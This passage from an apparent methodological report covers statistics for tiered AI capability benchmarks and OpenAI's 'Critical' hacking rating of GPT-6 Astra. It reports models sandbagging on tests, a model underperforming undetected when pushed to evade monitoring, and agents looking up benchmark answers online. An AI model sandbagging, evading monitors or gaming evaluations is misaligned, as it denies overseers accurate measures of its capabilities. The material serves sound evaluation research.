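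An inversion may also lead people to suspect that a model has hidden abilities or is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o3 and o4-mini sometimes sandbagged when it served a goal the testers had given them. But chance, task mix and faulty tasks all produce inversions without any intent. An inversion would also be an odd result for a model trying to look harmless. Threshold decisions depend mainly on the hard tier, so such a model would do better to pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, which would produce scores in the expected order.

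Further tests can help tell the explanations apart. If chance caused the inversion, it should usually disappear when the tester draws new tasks for both tiers. If the mix of tasks caused it, it should disappear when the tester compares tasks of the same kind. If the agent program caused it, a better program should raise the lower score. If the model is sandbagging, it should do better on the same tasks when it believes that nothing depends on the result, or after training that rewards it for solving them.

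METR looked for sandbagging more directly in GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of the model's reasoning, which helped METR judge that strategic underperformance was unlikely. It also describes a checklist of questions for OpenAI, whose answers increased METR's confidence in its measurements. These checks are relevant to Irregular's observation that GPT-5 abandoned approaches that would have worked, which could be sandbagging. But METR's review covered its own evaluation, not Irregular's transcripts.

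Reading a newer model's reasoning may not reveal whether it underperformed deliberately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that the model does so habitually, but it makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence than it was for GPT-5.

### The decision to rate GPT-6 Astra "Critical"

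A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company tightened security and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the level.

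The table shows the main evidence, most of it from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's previous leading model, which the company had rated High.

| Test | Sample | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: known flaws in a browser component | 41 flaws | 100% |
| Internal version with recently disclosed flaws | 20 flaws | much higher success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol |
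| Sandbox Bench: almost entirely unknown flaws | 22 targets | 10 solved, against 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Expert-supervised work on real software | a browser and an operating system | working attacks on both |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber: real software and devices | 226 challenges | 86 solved, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI had by then retired its CTF suite because models were solving nearly all of it. A saturated test can confirm that a model is at least High but cannot show how far above that level it is. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes how near-maximum benchmark scores had obscured a large gap in the ability to develop attacks between GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

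ExploitBench had a different weakness, which was that memory could inflate its scores. OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of the published flaws, because in one task the model failed with the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling another. The company therefore built the 20-item version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. This removed the memory problem but made the test smaller, and 20 items give a standard error of about 11 points for a single score near 50%.

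Small tests are better suited to comparing two models on the same items. On Sandbox Bench, Astra solved at least nine targets that Sol did not, and Sol solved at most one that Astra did not. If the two models were equally good, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. But Astra could be much better than Sol without reaching the Critical threshold, and no score on these benchmarks corresponds to "many" well-defended systems.

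The work on real software comes closest to the definition. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the defences in the public release, which made it an easier target than its label implied. They caught the error before it could cause a false alarm and asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

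One verified attack on the official version of a browser is enough to show that Astra can ever do such a thing, however many other targets there are, so the small sample is not a problem for that question. A failure on one browser would have shown much less, for the same reason that zero out of four showed little.

The word "many" in the definition makes the model's success rate important, but the sample here is even smaller. By the same calculation as before, two successes out of two are compatible with a model that could defeat only 16% of such targets. That calculation also assumes the targets were drawn at random, but OpenAI chose them. The company describes its targets as "including" a browser and an operating-system kernel, which leaves open whether it tried others and how those attempts ended.

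FrontierCyber has a far larger sample, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks it down by tier.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% |

Astra scored nine points higher on the hard tier than on the medium one, and Sol's scores rose from easy to hard. Irregular gives the size of only the Elite tier, which has seven challenges. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the totals imply roughly 70 to 130 medium challenges and 30 to 125 hard ones. At those sizes, Astra's nine-point gap is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

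The difficulty labels are also predictions. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, nobody plants flaws in these systems, so nobody knows in advance how hard one will be to find. Irregular estimates the difficulty from features such as how complex the software is, how thoroughly others have examined it and how strong its defences are. It warns that the estimate for any single challenge can be wrong, and it judges a model by the pattern across the whole suite, including partial progress. The increase from 34 to 86 solved challenges does not depend on how Irregular sorted them, so the inversion is no reason to doubt it.

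A fixed pass mark on this benchmark would be risky because the challenges change as companies update their software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in an earlier snapshot. Sol solved 15% in the snapshot used for Astra, so it would have fallen below a 12% pass mark in one report and above it in the next. Irregular accepts comparisons between models only when they are tested on the same snapshot at the same time.

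Neither model solved an Elite challenge, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In 2025, Irregular had concluded from a zero on the top tier that GPT-5 would be of limited help to attackers. In 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical despite a zero on the top tier. OpenAI's interpretation is sounder, because seven failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 41%, and because there were verified attacks on real software to weigh against them.

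Irregular's finding still appears to conflict with OpenAI's, since the Critical level is about hardened targets. Differences between the tests could explain this. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 subagents, copies of the model that work in parallel, and allowed it a total of 41 hours on the browser. Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. The two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened", and neither has published a list of its targets. AISI later found that Astra could defeat a defended network on its Zero Energy range, but that result covers only one network.

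A false alarm would have done harm, because OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities, and warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. A false all-clear could have given attackers a tool for breaking into critical systems. If a false all-clear is much worse, a developer should act when it cannot rule a level out, as OpenAI did in August 2026. OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology a year earlier, when it treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. For hacking, OpenAI ruled GPT-5 below High. Under the rule it used for biology, four failed challenges could not have justified that ruling, so the ruling would have had to rest on the CTF and cyber-range results.

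## How to report results by tier

OpenAI published the count for GPT-5's hard challenges, zero out of four, so readers can work out how weak that evidence was. For its own CTF tiers, OpenAI published only percentages, so nobody outside the company can put a proper interval around them. Many publications give even less. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

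### Six things to publish

A tester who publishes the following, in this order, lets readers check an inversion for themselves.

1. Who set the difficulty labels, when, and by what rule. If someone chose the labels after seeing how models did, the labels are not independent evidence of difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a scoring system for simulated attacks, has the designers rate each attack before any AI system attempts it. Irregular also requires a peer review of the ratings.

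2. The number of tasks solved and the total in each tier, beside the percentage. Mistral Large 3's 33% on the longest SWE-bench Verified tasks looks very different as "one of three". If some tasks are variants of each other, the tester should also give the number of independent groups, as Miller recommends.

3. The task mix, as a table of categories by tier. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the subject seems to matter more than the label. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* estimated how hard each question was for 22 models. Chemistry questions were particularly hard, but the median difficulty was nearly the same whether the writers had labelled a question "hard undergraduate", "hard graduate" or "expert".

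4. The attempts, budget, agent program and scoring rule for each tier. AISI gave its harder tiers 20 times as many tokens, and a reader who missed this could easily misread the scores.

5. The result for every task, with its tier, category, number of attempts and number of successes. This is the most useful item on the list, because readers can calculate nearly everything else from it.

6. An interval for the difference between tiers, in addition to one for each tier. An inversion is a claim about a difference, and two separate intervals do not show directly how uncertain that difference is.

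The fourth item includes money. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes a model that solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of its attempts. Each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average, which many attackers could afford. If no attempt solves a task, Irregular wants testers to state how much they spent, since failure after $10,000 means much more than failure after $2.

It also helps to report pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, alongside pass@k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) analyses both. In the first section's example of how changing k can reverse the ranking of two tiers, the tier that scored 97% on pass@10 would score almost zero on pass^10, while the other would score 40% on both.

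The agent program matters most when the tester wants to draw conclusions about the model alone. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used results from 22 agent benchmarks to measure how reliably each benchmark ranks what it tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. For complete systems, meaning a model with its agent program, reliability was at least 0.94 on every benchmark. For the underlying models, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise model reliability by at most about 0.10, because the benchmarks had tried too few agent programs.

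A tester who has results for each task can publish them with almost no extra work, and Stanford AIMS already hosts such results for the benchmark by Ouyang and colleagues. If the tasks must stay secret, the tester can replace their names with codes. Publishing full logs is even better. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, released the logs of 21,730 agent runs and used a language model to help search some of them. They found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online, and an agent program that contained leaked test data. They discarded that program's results, which had looked valid from the scores alone.

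### Intervals for one tier

The right interval depends on whether the claim is about accuracy on these tasks only, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, or on all similar tasks, which it calls generalized accuracy. The methods below are for generalized accuracy.

Miller popularised error bars for language-model tests and recommends calculating them with the normal approximation, as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that this method fails on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks, and they cite MLE-bench and FrontierMath as examples. In their simulations, where the true success rate was known, the method's "95%" intervals contained that rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 tasks, and less often with fewer tasks.

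The cause is that the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) uses the observed score p. When a model fails every task, p is 0 and so is the standard error. The Wilson interval avoids this by trying out possible true rates. It keeps every rate m for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of m, with the standard error calculated from m. Solving for the two end points gives

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

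where z is 1.96 and n is the number of tasks.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead. Its upper end is the true rate at which the observed result or a lower one would have a 2.5% chance. Its lower end is the true rate at which the observed result or a higher one would have a 2.5% chance. The 60% upper limit given earlier for zero out of four is a Clopper–Pearson limit.

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
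|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 (GPT-5, hard challenges) | 0% to 0% | 0% to 49% | 0% to 60% |
| 7 of 13 (o3, medium challenges) | 27% to 81% | 29% to 77% | 25% to 81% |
| 11 of 12 (Gemini 3 Pro, hardest tasks) | 76% to 107% | 65% to 99% | 62% to 99.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals because Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than necessary on average. That is good advice for a leaderboard, but the more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval is safer for a capability threshold. A model that can solve half of all hard challenges will fail all four in a random sample 6% of the time, yet the Wilson interval for zero out of four excludes a 50% solve rate.

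Arawjo went further and built a software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. This would stop people from over-interpreting tiny tiers, but it would also remove the interval where readers need it most. An interval of "0% to 60%" shows readers that the tier can't support a conclusion, which they may not realize if they see only "0%".

Exact counts and the Wilson formula both require a single yes-or-no result per task, so five attempts at each of 15 tasks do not count as 75 tasks. R&D-Agent won 14 medals in 75 high-tier attempts. Treating those attempts as separate tasks gives a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, less than half the roughly 10 points from treating the 15 competitions as the sample.

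### Repeated attempts and related tasks

When a model attempts each task more than once, a tester can use Miller's variance formula or a two-stage bootstrap. In the bootstrap, the computer draws n tasks at random from a tier of n, allowing repeats. For each task drawn, it draws as many attempts as the tester made at that task, again allowing repeats, and then recalculates the tier's score. It does this for both tiers several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences between their scores forms the interval. OpenAI's bootstrap resamples only the attempts.

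The two-stage bootstrap works for almost any scoring rule, including pass@k and KernelBench's average speedup. With few attempts, its interval can be too wide, because the second stage adds some attempt noise that is already in the spread between task scores. With few tasks, the interval tends to be too narrow, because the bootstrap can only redraw the tasks it has. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals did poorly in small samples, and Arawjo warns against using them below 100 items. Most of the tiers in the earlier cases are smaller than that, and for those a Bayesian model of tasks and attempts is better, although it takes more work.

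Clusters of similar tasks need a separate correction. If each source supplies v tasks to a tier, and the results of two tasks from one source have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (v − 1)ρ).

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school arithmetic problem. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals for the second design contained the true score only 51% of the time.

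A common remedy is to resample whole clusters. This raised the figure to 85% with ten templates, but it fails when there are very few clusters. For sets of 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two code repositories, such intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. For sets from one repository they never did, because tasks from a single repository provide no information about how much repositories differ.

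Qiu estimates ρ from other results, such as earlier models' scores on the same benchmark. For the ten templates, ρ was about 0.74, so the interval had to be 2.8 times as wide. After this correction, intervals for pass@1 contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic designs. The correction was not enough for pass@16, where intervals contained the true score as little as 76% of the time.

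Similar tasks can also appear in different tiers. GSM-Symbolic, for example, has easier and harder versions of the same original question. The tiers' scores are then not independent, so a bootstrap should draw each family of similar tasks as a unit, including its tasks in every tier.

### An interval for the difference

Many readers compare two scores by checking whether their intervals overlap, and *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when they do not. This rule is stricter than checking whether an interval for the difference excludes zero. If two scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.9 times that standard error, while a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds 2.8 times it.

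For small counts, Bowyer and colleagues point to a method that Newcombe published in 1998, which combines two Wilson intervals. If the tiers score p₁ and p₂, with Wilson intervals from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂, the interval for p₁ − p₂ runs from

(p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

to

(p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²).

In the invented CTF example from the first section, the hard tier scored 8 of 15 and the easy tier 14 of 30. The hard tier's lead is 7 percentage points, with an interval from −22 to 34.

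Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval, which is easier to program. It starts by treating all true success rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n tasks, the true rate has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s. The tester draws a few thousand random rates from each tier's distribution, subtracts them in pairs, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. The same draws give the probability that the harder tier has the higher true success rate, which is usually what people want to know about an inversion.

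### Three ways to adjust the scores

The simplest adjustment is to reweight each tier to a common task mix. In the invented example, giving cryptography and web tasks half the weight each produces

easy: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%

hard: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 70% = 45%.

The raw scores were 47% and 53%, so the inversion disappears.

Reweighting assumes the categories capture the differences that matter. If the hard web tasks used an older, better-known kind of flaw, splitting by "web" and "cryptography" would not reveal it. Reweighting also requires enough tasks in each category of each tier. The hard tier has only five cryptography tasks, which now make up half of its score, and the standard error of the reweighted 10-point gap is about 14 points. The adjustment corrects the bias in this example, but the corrected gap could still be due to chance. A tester should choose the weights before seeing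 the scores, since other weights can give a different answer when the gap varies by category.

Qiu tested the method on SWE-bench Verified. Drawing 40 tasks from a few repositories gave scores that were 3 to 4 points too low on average. Reweighting by difficulty removed most of that error and made the scores less variable.

Partial pooling moves each tier's score towards a shared average, and moves the noisiest scores furthest. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) describes it as a compromise between analysing every group separately and merging them all. Suppose a tier has an observed score y with variance V, and the true rates of the tiers vary around an average μ with variance T. The adjusted score is

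(T × y + V × μ) / (T + V).

R&D-Agent with o1-preview scored 8.95% on 38 medium competitions and 18.67% on 15 high ones. The average over all 53 is 11.7%. If the true rates typically lie about 5 points from that average, T is 0.05², or 0.0025. Using the sampling variances from the MLE-bench calculation, 0.0021 for medium and 0.0101 for high, the adjusted scores are 10.2% and 13.1%. The inversion shrinks from 9.7 points to 2.9.

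This result depends heavily on T. If the true rates typically lay 20 points from the average, the scores would be 9.1% and 17.3%, close to the originals. Two or three tiers are too few to estimate T, so the tester has to assume it or take it from other models or benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues used a much larger model of this type for their 22 benchmarks. They warn that it can produce estimates even for comparisons with weak data, and that prior assumptions cannot replace missing evidence.

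The third method, isotonic regression, forces the scores into the expected order. It starts with the easiest tier and moves towards the hardest. Wherever a harder tier scores higher than the one before it, the method replaces both scores with their average, weighted by the number of tasks. If the new average is out of order with an earlier tier, that tier joins the group too. For R&D-Agent, the low tier stays at 48.18%, and the other two merge:

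(38 × 8.95% + 15 × 18.67%) / 53 = 11.7%.

| R&D-Agent with o1-preview | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 8.95% | 18.67% |
| Partial pooling, T = 0.0025 | 10.2% | 13.1% |
| Isotonic regression | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Isotonic regression assumes that the true success rate never rises from an easier tier to a harder one. If that is correct, merging the scores of out-of-order tiers reduces noise without assuming how far apart their true rates are. But readers can't test the assumption with the adjusted scores, because those scores never show a harder tier above an easier one.

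On KernelBench, DeepSeek R1 scored 12%, 36% and 2% on the three tiers, and isotonic regression changes these scores to 24%, 24% and 2%. The new scores look reasonable, but they hide R1's gains from merging steps in tier 2, which appeared on six types of chip. Partial pooling with the same T of 0.0025 would still leave tier 2 about 15 points ahead of tier 1, because its 100 tasks carry more weight than MLE-bench's 15.

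So a tester should first calculate the interval for the difference between tiers. For R&D-Agent it runs from about −11 to 30 points, which is compatible with equal or correctly ordered tiers, so merging them does no harm. For R1 it runs from about 13 to 35 points if the tasks are independent, which contradicts the assumption that the harder tier scores no higher than the easier one. Either way, the main table should show the raw scores, with the adjusted ones beside them.

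### Relabelling tasks after seeing the results

When models easily solve a task labelled "hard", there is a good case for changing the label. Readers will use the label to judge the task's difficulty, and a task with an unintended shortcut is easier than its designer thought. Keeping the old label for consistency would repeat a known mistake in every later report.

The case against relabelling tasks is that the people who do it can produce any order of tiers, often without meaning to. They tend to recheck surprising results, which in a hard tier are the successes. Suppose a model solves 6 of 12 hard tasks, and a reviewer who checks only those six decides that two were easy. The score falls from 50% to 40%, or 4 of 10, purely because the review was selective. If the reviewer had also checked the six failures and found two easy tasks among them, the model would have solved 4 of the 8 remaining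 tasks and its score would still be 50%.

The objection is decisive against relabelling tasks by pass rate and then scoring the same models, because this puts the tiers in order almost automatically. It is weaker when the reasons for relabelling would hold whichever model had taken the test, such as a shortcut in the task's code or new measurements of how long people take. In a fair procedure, a reviewer who does not know the results checks every task in every tier, and the new labels are frozen before the next model is tested. The tester then reports the current model's scores under both sets of labels, so that readers can see whether the inversion exists under only one.

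### SOLVE

One way to reduce the need for relabelling is to make the original judgement more systematic. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes a method for rating hacking challenges that involve finding a software flaw and writing a program to exploit it. The evaluator, who must know the intended solution, rates four components from 0 to 10:

- how hard the code is to read and analyse
- how hard the flaw is to find
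- how hard it is to exploit
- how much specialist knowledge the challenge requires

A formula combines the four into a total close to the highest, since one very hard step can block an attacker even if the others are easy. A total below 4 is easy, 4 to 6.9 is medium, 7 to 8.9 is hard, and 9 or above is expert.

Irregular checked the method on 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. SOLVE scores explained 83% of the variation in the number of teams that solved a challenge (on a logarithmic scale) and 72% of the variation in first-solve times. The two human measures explained 88% of each other's variation, so SOLVE had little room to do better. With only 16 challenges, the 83% figure has a 95% interval from about 57% to 94%. Irregular also chose the challenges itself.

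The ratings also agreed well with the competition's own labels, so SOLVE's main advantage is that ratings from different sources use one scale and come with reasons. An outsider can dispute the rating for code length, for example, which is not possible when a problem is only labeled "hard".

Two experts may rate the same challenge differently, and they can't rate one whose flaw nobody has found yet, which excludes much of the newest testing. Irregular also says it is unclear whether difficulty is similar for people and for models.

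Irregular later extended the method to attacks with many steps. SOLVE+ rates each step separately and combines n scores c₁ to cₙ with the formula

ln(e^c₁ + ... + e^cₙ − (n − 1)).

Two scores of 3.0 combine to 3.7, and ten combine to 5.3, so a chain of ten easy steps is rated as a medium attack. Like GAIA, the formula counts steps, but it gives hard ones far more weight. The total also includes up to two points for how hard the whole operation is to plan. In Irregular's worked example, based on the methods of a Russian espionage group, the hardest of ten steps scores 3.4 and the whole attack scores 5.4. Irregular publishes the step scores alongside the total because two attacks with the same total can require quite different skills.

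### Tiers or a continuous scale

SOLVE gives each challenge a numerical difficulty score and then sorts the scores into bands, so a tester has to decide whether to report results by score or by band. A challenge that scores 3.9 is easy and one that scores 4.0 is medium, although two evaluators could easily differ by more than 0.1. A continuous scale avoids these arbitrary borders. It also uses all the tasks in a single estimate, while tiers split them into small groups whose estimates have large errors.

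The scale is only as reliable as its measure of difficulty, and both human times and difficulties inferred from models have the weaknesses described earlier. A fitted curve also usually assumes, as isotonic regression does, that scores never rise with difficulty, and it extends that assumption to difficulties where the benchmark has few tasks.

Tiers are cruder than a scale such as a time horizon or ability score, but easier to inspect. A row with "easy 18 of 18, medium 8 of 14, hard 0 of 4" shows that the easy tier is saturated and the hard tier is tiny, which a single score would hide. Tiers are the better choice for a main table that non-specialists will use, provided that the tester fixes the borders in advance and avoids tiers with only a handful of tasks. A scale is more useful for tracking progress over years, as old tiers become saturated. Readers can calculate both if they have the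 result and difficulty rating for each task.

### A published result, rewritten

OpenAI's system card for o3 gives the number of challenges the model solved in each tier of Pattern Labs' hacking tests, along with average success rates by skill: 51% for avoiding detection, 29% for attacking networks, and 29% for finding and exploiting flaws. A report could present the same results as follows.

| Item | Easy | Medium | Hard |
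|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 16 of 19 (84%) | 7 of 13 (54%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 95% interval (Wilson) | 62% to 94% | 29% to 77% | 0% to 49% |
| Lead over the next tier | 30 points (−1 to 57) | 54 points (−1 to 77) | |
| Task mix | not published | not published | not published |
| Attempts and budget per task | not published | not published | not published |
| Result for each task | not published | not published | not published |

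*Labels:* easy, medium and hard; the system card does not state who set them, when, or by what rule.

The tier counts and the skill averages appear to use different scoring rules. The model solved 23 of the 36 challenges, or 64%, which is higher than all three skill averages. The counts probably include any challenge solved at least once, while the averages cover all attempts.

o3 solved a smaller share of the challenges in each harder tier. Both intervals for the differences just include zero, so the counts alone do not quite establish the order. The Bayesian method gives about a 4% probability that o3's true success rate is higher on hard challenges than on medium ones.

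o3's score of zero on the hard tier is compatible with a true success rate of up to 60% by the Clopper–Pearson method, so it cannot support a claim in a threshold decision that o3 is unable to solve hard challenges.

Pattern Labs would need no new experiments to fill in the missing rows.
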